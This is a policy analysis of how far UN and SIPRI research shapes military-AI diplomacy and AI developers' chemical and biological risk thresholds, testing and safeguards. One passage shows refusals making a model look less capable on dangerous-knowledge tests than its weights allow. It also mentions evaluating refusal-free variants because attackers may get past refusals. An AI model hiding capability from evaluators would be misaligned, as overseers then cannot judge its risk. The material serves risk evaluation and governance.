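| 25 people in the BWC course | People trained in depth | Whether they still work on the treaty |

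About 6,500 of the 21,000 participants attended the first conference on AI, Security and Ethics. UNIDIR's four main conferences together drew nearly 9,000, so the other 171 events averaged about 70 people each. Total attendance more than doubled from the year before, which shows growing interest, although a small meeting of negotiators may matter more than a conference with thousands of people watching online.

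The figure of 193 countries for downloads is easy to misread because the UN also has 193 member states. One student downloading a study in each country could produce this figure, even if no foreign ministry had opened any of the studies.

The training figures are smaller but more informative. The BWC course lasted five months and brought together diplomats and scientists, mostly from the global South. They spent a week in Geneva, where they took part in a simulation and met the working group on strengthening the treaty. Participants are likely to understand the negotiations better, but diplomats change posts every few years and may take their knowledge with them. UNIDIR could ask participants two years after the course whether they still work on the treaty and which UNIDIR studies they have used.

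### The call for views on military AI

The best way to trace UNIDIR's influence on AI policy is through the process that began with resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. States asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, mainly on uses other than autonomous weapons, and to report back. They explicitly excluded civilian AI.

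UNODA invited submissions on 12 February 2025 and gave governments until 11 April to reply. UNIDIR offered them help through *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), which provided background, points to consider and suggested reading, much of it by UNIDIR. Persi Paoli and Afina wanted the Secretary-General to receive a "geographically representative range of perspectives". UNIDIR held its AI conference two weeks before the deadline and later described it as an ideal place for participants to refine their replies. On 4 April, Afina briefed an informal meeting of the Security Council on AI.

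UNIDIR's own submission is dated the day of the deadline. It is a condensed version of the ten-step road map that the institute published in July. Guterres issued his report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), on 5 June, before the road map came out.

Most of the report summarises what states wrote. Submissions from research institutes, companies and campaign groups appear only in an annex, so UNIDIR could influence the summary only through a government that had adopted its ideas. It could more directly influence the final section, in which Guterres gives his own conclusions. The table compares those conclusions with UNIDIR's submission.

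| Subject | UNIDIR, 11 April 2025 | Guterres's conclusions, 5 June 2025 | What others had written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | A "comprehensive platform" with "regular institutional dialogue" | A "dedicated and inclusive process" | Several states wanted a dedicated process; others opposed a new one |
| Regional confidence-building measures | Tailored to local security | Tailored to the characteristics of AI | States mentioned regional talks and confidence-building as separate priorities |
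| Help for states with less expertise | Global training programmes | Capacity-building so that all states can take part | Already in resolution 79/239 |
| Companies, researchers and civil society | Involve them | Involve them | Already in resolution 79/239 |
| Voluntary norms | Develop them from common principles | No recommendation | Several states opposed the idea |
| National strategies, oversight bodies and military training | Recommended | No recommendation | Some states described their own strategies and bodies |
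| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Humans should make any decision on nuclear use | Several states stressed human control |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | States should evaluate how AI affects the treaties | Several states raised the danger |

The passage on regional confidence-building measures is the most likely sign of UNIDIR's influence. The resolution does not mention such measures, and both UNIDIR and Guterres wanted regional organisations to design them. But those in Europe and the Americas had already adopted similar measures for cybersecurity, so an official who knew that field could have suggested the same for AI.

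Guterres left out UNIDIR's proposals for voluntary norms, talks between regions and almost all the national measures. Some of these ideas appeared in a later report to the General Assembly, in which the United Nations called it critical to govern military AI from design to retirement and noted that more states were adopting national strategies. Both points are in UNIDIR's road map, but the resolution had already covered the life cycle of military AI.

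On weapons of mass destruction, Guterres went well beyond UNIDIR's submission. He wrote that AI can lower the barrier to chemical and biological weapons for states and others. He stated this as a fact and cited no study, although specialists disagree about it. UNODA's online library also holds the full road map by Persi Paoli and colleagues. In its short box on these weapons, they describe possible uses of AI but do not claim that it lowers the barrier. Guterres's claim more likely came from the states that raised the danger and from his own staff.

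UNIDIR had asked for a regular UN dialogue and Guterres for a dedicated process, but states agreed only to a single meeting. Bruun and colleagues report that on 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Companies, academics and civil society could take part, as UNIDIR had wanted. Bruun and colleagues see the meeting as a possible step towards a lasting process.

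States also decided that the meeting should discuss Guterres's conclusions. This put his warning about chemical and biological weapons before the diplomats who met in June 2026. According to the campaigners who wrote about the meeting, the discussions covered these weapons. UNIDIR's submission therefore had no visible role in bringing the subject to the talks.

### The working group on biological weapons

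UNIDIR's influence on the BWC working group is harder to trace. In 2025 the institute briefed states on the group's work and organised events with UNODA, including the November session on AI. But the group ended the year without an agreed final report that could be checked for UNIDIR's ideas.

UNIDIR reports that the working group and its members praised its activities, but does not claim that a briefing led members to change the group's draft. The praise suggests that delegates found the help useful, which is a reason to continue it, but delegates may praise a briefing and still follow the instructions they already had.

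The proposed scientific advisory body, which states had not yet created in August 2026, may offer a better test of the research's influence. If they create it, a researcher could compare its structure with the options in UNIDIR's 2021 study and check which governments introduced each feature, and when. Influence on the body's design might also matter more than a sentence about AI in a report, because the body could examine AI regularly.

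### Influence or coincidence

A government's statement may resemble UNIDIR's research because its diplomats read the research or because both drew on the same source. The dangers listed in Argentina's reply to the call for views include a lower threshold for using force, biased algorithms and the spread of autonomous systems to armed groups. UNIDIR also raised biased data and the spread of AI to armed groups, but all three dangers already appear in resolution 79/239. Argentina also warned against premature regulation and abstained in the December 2025 vote, so it used some of the same terms as UNIDIR but did not support the talks UNIDIR wanted.

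A match between UNIDIR's ideas and a text is stronger evidence of influence when the idea is distinctive. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that UNIDIR influenced a text that calls for companies to be involved. The text would have a 90% chance of making this call if UNIDIR had influenced it, and a 70% chance if not, because so many people recommend it. The match raises the observer's belief only to 56%. If the text instead contained an unusual proposal, with a 30% chance of appearing under UNIDIR's influence and a 3% chance otherwise, the belief would rise to 91%. Most of the matches in the table involve common recommendations.

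Other organisations made similar points. In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, asked Guterres to focus on the dual-use nature of AI, among other subjects. Guterres later warned that armed forces might adopt civilian AI. His warning is closer to Project Ploughshares' concern than to anything in UNIDIR's submission, but he could easily have reached the same view without either submission.

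The submissions were also not independent of one another. In its submission, Microsoft mentioned its part in UNIDIR's RAISE group. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain also replied, and Afina and Persi Paoli wrote for its expert paper series. When people who meet regularly recommend the same thing, they may all be repeating an idea from one of them. UNIDIR also works closely with UNODA, which collected the replies, so ideas could pass between them in conversation without being written down.

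UNIDIR's own researchers pointed out part of this problem a month before Guterres's report. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) welcomed open calls for views but found too little transparency about how outside submissions shape the final text. They added that some technical experts never hear of these calls, and that organisations in the global South often lack the capacity to reply.

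UNODA could make much of this influence traceable by publishing a short note with each report that names the submissions behind each recommendation. Researchers could also interview the officials who drafted the text and compare drafts from before and after a briefing. An official's recollection of taking a sentence from a UNIDIR paper is better evidence than similar wording, though officials may forget where they first met an idea or credit a paper out of politeness.

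### Why small delegations may depend on it more

A large foreign ministry can ask its own arms control department, military and scientists about AI. A small mission in Geneva may have one diplomat who covers disarmament along with several other subjects, and a free briefing note may be that diplomat's main source of technical advice.

The replies to the call for views suggest how large the difference is. Of the 193 UN members, 31 had replied by the deadline. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied, all except the United States and North Korea, compared with only 24 of the other 184 members, or 13%. About half of the 31 were European, counting Russia, and Egypt was the only African state. UNODA posted late replies on its website, so the final number may be higher.

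This is far from the representative range that UNIDIR meant its briefing note to encourage. Even fewer small states might have replied without the note, but it did not remove the main obstacles. A government may lack staff, have no settled position, or see little reason to spend time on a technology its armed forces do not use. Bruun and colleagues point out that 73 states replied to a similar call in 2024 on autonomous weapons, which diplomats had by then discussed for a decade. They infer that states have more capacity to address that subject, or more developed positions on it.

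Relying on one institute also carries a risk, because a delegation that models its text on UNIDIR's may copy its omissions. A diplomat who based a reply on UNIDIR's submission would have had a sensible list of measures for military AI but nothing on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. UNIDIR could reduce this risk by adding a page on these weapons to its next briefing note, with the main evidence on both sides.

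### The view that politics matters more

A sceptic could argue that better studies change little because governments disagree about their interests, not the facts. The votes support this. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration and growing international tension probably contributed to the shift, along with objections to the text. The number of states voting against resolutions on military AI rose from two to five in a year, and the five included the United States, Russia and Israel.

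Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for the view that research can influence governments. After years of expert talks, governments still disagree on whether new rules are necessary. According to Bruun and colleagues, some of their disputes about definitions sound technical but are really about which weapons future rules would cover. Research cannot settle that question for a government that wants to keep a particular weapon.

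Research probably has less influence on binding agreements between the major powers than on measures that do not need every state's consent. The General Assembly decides by majority, so the June 2026 exchanges went ahead although the United States and Russia had voted against them. States can also adopt UNIDIR's recommendations for national action without an international agreement.

UNIDIR already collects national policies in its AI Policy Portal, so it could check how many governments adopt these measures after receiving its advice. Stricter testing or better records in a single defence ministry would be a modest result, but easier to trace than a phrase in a UN resolution.

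## Whether the research reaches AI developers

AI companies could use UN research without waiting for states to agree, but there is little sign that they do. OpenAI's framework for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release does not mention UNIDIR, UNODA, UNICRI or SIPRI. The company relies on its own tests, outside biosecurity specialists, the US government and other AI companies. UN bodies could contribute at several points in that process, but they would have to offer something more specific than a survey of the risks.

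### A search for four names

One way to look for influence is to check which organisations developers name when they explain how they judge whether a model is dangerous. This involves searching each document for the names and abbreviations of the four bodies, counting any mention, and noting which organisations appear instead. A general reference to the United Nations does not count.

The search covers all of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and parts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. OpenAI was still rating models under the framework in October 2026, although it had announced in August that it was rewriting it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In the report, the search covers the list of contributors, the text on biological and chemical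 risks, and references 248 to 349. Those are 102 of the report's 1,451 references, a total taken from *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia.

The search did not cover the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Chinese developers. It also left out the Frontier Model Forum's papers on biosecurity and the companies' system cards, which are the reports they publish about each new model. These documents count as neither hits nor misses.

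| Text searched | Hits | Who appears instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, whole text | None | Frontier Model Forum, US government, Anthropic, Meta |
| Bengio and colleagues, contributors | None, though the UN nominated a member of the advisory panel | Universities, research institutes, AI companies, governments |
| Bengio and colleagues, text on biological and chemical risks | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
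| Bengio and colleagues, references 248 to 349 | None by name, but one study that UNICRI co-wrote | Universities, AI companies, research groups such as Epoch AI |

Bengio and colleagues cite only one UNICRI study, a 2020 report on criminal uses of AI produced with Europol and Trend Micro (reference 290). Searching their reference list for "UNICRI" does not find it because they credit it to Europol alone and link to a copy on Trend Micro's website. The study deals with ordinary crime and appears among works on deepfakes and fraud, so the citation is not evidence that UN research on chemical or biological weapons has reached anyone.

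The result for the international review is also weak because the search left out most of the references that support the review's passage on biological and chemical risks, numbers 528 to 601. A UN study could be among them. The sample of 102 references is also small. If the full list contained ten UN publications, a random sample of that size would miss all ten about half the time.

The result for OpenAI is firmer because the search covers the whole framework. OpenAI credits two ideas to competitors. Its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and it drew on Meta's framework to write the criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Companies evidently borrow from documents that resemble their own. A UN body that wanted OpenAI to use its research might do better to draft a criterion or a reporting template than to publish another account of the debate.

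### How a developer decides that a model is dangerous

Developers start with a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds the threshold, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards.

OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it could give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what people could get from the tools of 2021, so that the standard stays the same as people get used to chatbots. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to equipment and make a biological threat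 from start to finish without human help. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and, if a model reaches Critical, to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

Anthropic's two thresholds divide the danger in a similar way. According to *CB Threat Models*, a web page about Anthropic's definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers weapons that someone has developed before, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares the two wordings. The old one concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the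 new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model could give specific information that saved even experts substantial time. If Blum is right that terrorists do not need a new chemical agent, CB-1 is the more important threshold for terrorism. CB-2 would matter more for a state that wanted a weapon its rivals could not detect or treat.

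OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get around the refusals. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order slower checks, such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by human experts.

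Refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the model's results on a test of dangerous biological knowledge that OpenAI drew up with Gryphon Scientific. The model got 78.3% of the questions right, judged by its most frequent answer in 32 attempts, which was just below the 80% indicative threshold for a High rating. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0%. With this adjustment the model passed the threshold in three of four tests, and OpenAI kept its rating at High.

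OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 63.3% on the same test before any adjustment. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology version, which OpenAI gave no extra training. But GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, compared with 9.4% for GPT-Rosalind-6. An outsider who could test only the public model might conclude that it was much less capable in biology than GPT-Rosalind-6. This supports SIPRI's recommendation that approved outsiders should be able to test models without safety restrictions.

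Small differences in method also affect the scores. That same day, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's result on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. A diplomat citing such a figure would need to know the test conditions.

A developer's risk rating depends on judgement as well as measurement. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks online, as High capability in biology and chemistry. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company wrote that it was taking a precautionary approach, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had already said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach this level. Bengio and colleagues report that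 Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out.

Rating a model "High" as a precaution is sensible because wrongly calling it safe could lead to deaths, which would be far worse than the inconvenience to the company of a mistaken "High". Because the rating is precautionary, UN researchers should not cite it as proof that a chatbot can help someone build a weapon.

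After a High rating, OpenAI has to make a case for its safeguards. It can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI depends more on the last argument for GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses fewer requests. Customers must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, restrict access to authorised users, and have a qualified person review the model's results before they affect an experiment or publication.

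OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, examines the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The group may consult independent experts but does not have to.

Bengio and colleagues find that developers have done less to evaluate chemical risks than biological ones. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. These tests could miss a model that gives poor advice on growing a virus but good advice on making a nerve agent.

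In April 2025, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of subjects that need more research before it can track them fully. Its reasons were that the necessary expertise is classified and that a bomb requires fissile material and special equipment. It plans to work on these dangers with the US government, which leaves a UN institute little opportunity to contribute.

### Where UN research could enter

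UN bodies would be most useful in the early steps, before a company has a model ready for release. The table lists suggestions for each step.

| Step | What UN research could add | Form it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Evidence on past attempts to make weapons | Case records that show at which stage each attempt failed |
| Testing | More attention to chemistry, and advice on what the treaties allow | Harmless substitute tasks and a short legal guide |
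| Expert red-teaming | Specialists from regions and languages that developers rarely cover | A list of people whom a developer can approach |
| Safeguards | Help with checking customers abroad | A contact in each country who can confirm that a laboratory is genuine |
| Release decision | Very little, because company leaders decide | A common format for publishing the reasons |

An analyst could sort the case records by the five stages in OpenAI's biology tests. In the German ricin case that Blum describes, for example, the weak point would be release. With 30 or 40 such records, a developer could see at which stages people most often failed and write more questions about those. UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre already work with police and prosecutors, who have access to much of the evidence.

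The legal guide may be the best opportunity to reach AI developers. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, may accidentally violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, but this leaves doubt about how well the results apply to weapons.

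UNODA serves the members of the BWC, and UNIDIR keeps a database of the laws they have passed to implement it. Together they could write a guide explaining which tests are clearly lawful in the main countries where developers work, and which require a government's permission. The guide would not bind a court, because states interpret their own treaties. But writing it would require no access to a model, it would contain no dangerous information, and AI companies have no special expertise in the subject. However, the database is the project that had to return money to its donor.

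UNICRI could help AI developers check their customers. A company in California can hardly tell whether a small laboratory in Central Asia or East Africa is genuine. UNICRI helps run a network with an official contact in each of 63 countries, and some of those officials could confirm that a laboratory exists and holds a licence. The developer could not rely on this alone, because a government with a secret weapons programme would vouch for its own front company, and an official might obstruct a university that had fallen out of favour with the government.

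### SIPRI's recommendations and the companies' record

Several steps that SIPRI recommended to industry in November 2025 resemble what companies were already doing. The table compares four of the recommendations with what companies did in 2025 and 2026.

| SIPRI's recommendation | What companies did | Could SIPRI's report have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Be more open about how they assess risk | OpenAI promised to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for a release | No, the promise dates from April 2025 |
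| Make independent evaluation safer and easier | OpenAI promised to use outside testers in some cases; Anthropic's 2026 policy has rules on external review | Not OpenAI's promise; possible for Anthropic's rules, but without direct evidence |
| Support better tests | The Frontier Model Forum helped fund a study of how much AI helps novices in practice | Unclear, because the date of the decision is uncertain |
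| Give small firms suitable material | OpenAI's framework contains nothing of this kind | Nothing to explain |

OpenAI's promises are conditional. It may shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property, and it uses outside testers only if suitable ones are available and it decides that a model needs deeper testing. Bengio and colleagues find that developers publish their biological and chemical results in varying detail, or withhold them, so SIPRI's complaint about uneven openness still applied in early 2026.

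Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a section on external review that covers the choice of reviewers, their access and what a review should contain. This section fits SIPRI's second recommendation, and Anthropic published it eight months after SIPRI's report. But Anthropic had enough other reasons to write such rules. OpenAI had provided for outside testing before SIPRI's report, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some safety practices legal requirements.

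The companies and SIPRI also reached similar conclusions about competition. SIPRI argued that no developer can be relied on to act carefully if its rivals do not. OpenAI had allowed for this seven months earlier in its framework, which lets it reduce its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to stay more protective than the other company, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI cannot have taken this provision from SIPRI's later report, and the problem is obvious to anyone who watches the industry.

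Publications can also agree because they draw on the same source. SIPRI refers to the 2022 drug-design experiment, as do Bengio and colleagues. Almost everyone who writes about AI and chemical weapons cites that experiment, so neither needed to learn of it from the other.

The recommendation on small firms addresses a serious weakness but has had the least visible effect. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another, 23% of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the best-performing tools were both (0.23 × 0.615). Developers of such tools would need advice before they publish, and they are less likely than OpenAI to have a safety team that could provide it.

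### Why developers may make little use of it

UNODA, UNIDIR and SIPRI wrote much of this research for diplomats, officials and educators, and the reports achieved their purpose. But an engineer writing test questions about toxins will find almost nothing in them to use, which explains much of the weak uptake.

The UN's slowness, which some people blame for its research not reaching AI developers, is at most a partial explanation. UNODA and SIPRI's project lasted three years, during which Anthropic issued the first four versions of its policy. Anthropic issued five more between February and July 2026. It could easily have reworded a particular threshold before a study of that threshold came out. But speed matters less for subjects that change slowly, such as the history of chemical attacks and the text of the BWC, so slowness cannot explain why there is no UN legal guide for people who test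 models.

Lack of access to models is a stronger explanation. Developers want to know what their own models can do, and UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI do not test models for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI has turned to Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio, which can supply test questions or scores. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues discuss also comes mostly from tests, such as a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A UN paper reporting that experts disagree about the risk gives developers no number to compare with a threshold.

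Other groups also have far more money for this work. SIPRI cites estimates that philanthropic funders spent $110 million to $130 million in 2024 on research and activities about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The EU's grant to UNODA and SIPRI was about €600,000 a year, less than a hundredth of that. An AI company that wants advice on catastrophic risk can consult many specialised groups before turning to the UN.

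Secrecy limits what a UN body could do even if it had the money. Company representatives told SIPRI that they preferred to share details of their safeguards only with other companies and government agencies. The UN serves 193 states, and a developer may suspect some of them of wanting the weapons its tests cover. The developer could reasonably withhold its test questions about nerve agents from an organisation in which all these governments have a say. This objection applies to test questions and detailed results, but not to a legal guide, case records with the methods removed, or a common format for public reports.

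UNIDIR's focus on military AI explains why a company that sells only to civilians might ignore UNIDIR, but not why it would ignore UNODA and SIPRI, whose project was about civilian AI from the start. The lack of usable test material seems to be the main reason that applies to all four bodies. The choice of audience is nearly as important and would be easier to change.

### Contacts that leave no citation

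Some developers have contact with these bodies. UNIDIR can share its ideas directly with Microsoft through RAISE, though the people who test the company's models for biological knowledge may never hear what the group discusses.

SIPRI and UNODA had closer contact with civilian developers at their six closed roundtables. Someone who attended could have later changed a test or a release plan without mentioning the UN. The companies could equally have influenced SIPRI, which used what they told it in its findings. Neither SIPRI nor UNODA has published an example of a company changing something after a roundtable.

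Righetti and Boulanin tried to reach developers another way, with a paper on open robotics that advises people who design robots and publish code. Engineers are more likely to read a paper by a fellow roboticist than a disarmament report. Their paper is a better test than OpenAI's framework of whether the research can reach practitioners, because the framework covers very different dangers.

The international review also involved people and companies with links to UNIDIR. Microsoft and Advai, which both have staff in RAISE, were among the industry reviewers. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the writers, is from Concordia AI, which sent a speaker to UNIDIR's briefing on frontier models in February 2026. Ideas may have passed between these groups in conversation. But the briefing took place in the same month that Bengio and colleagues published the review, too late to have had much effect on the text.

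When a document contains few citations, a missing citation is only weak evidence that the research had no influence. OpenAI's framework has six footnotes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that UN research influenced it, and assumes that OpenAI would cite research that influenced it one time in ten and would never cite research that did not. The missing citation then lowers that estimate only to about 28%.

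Searching all 1,451 references in the international review would be more informative than searching several short company policies, because the review's writers are supposed to cite what they use. If they credited influential research seven times in ten, finding no UN work in the list would lower the same 30% to 11%. All of these percentages are invented to illustrate the comparison.

A citation does not necessarily show influence. Bengio and colleagues cite the study by UNICRI, Europol and Trend Micro, but nothing suggests that any developer changed a model because of it.
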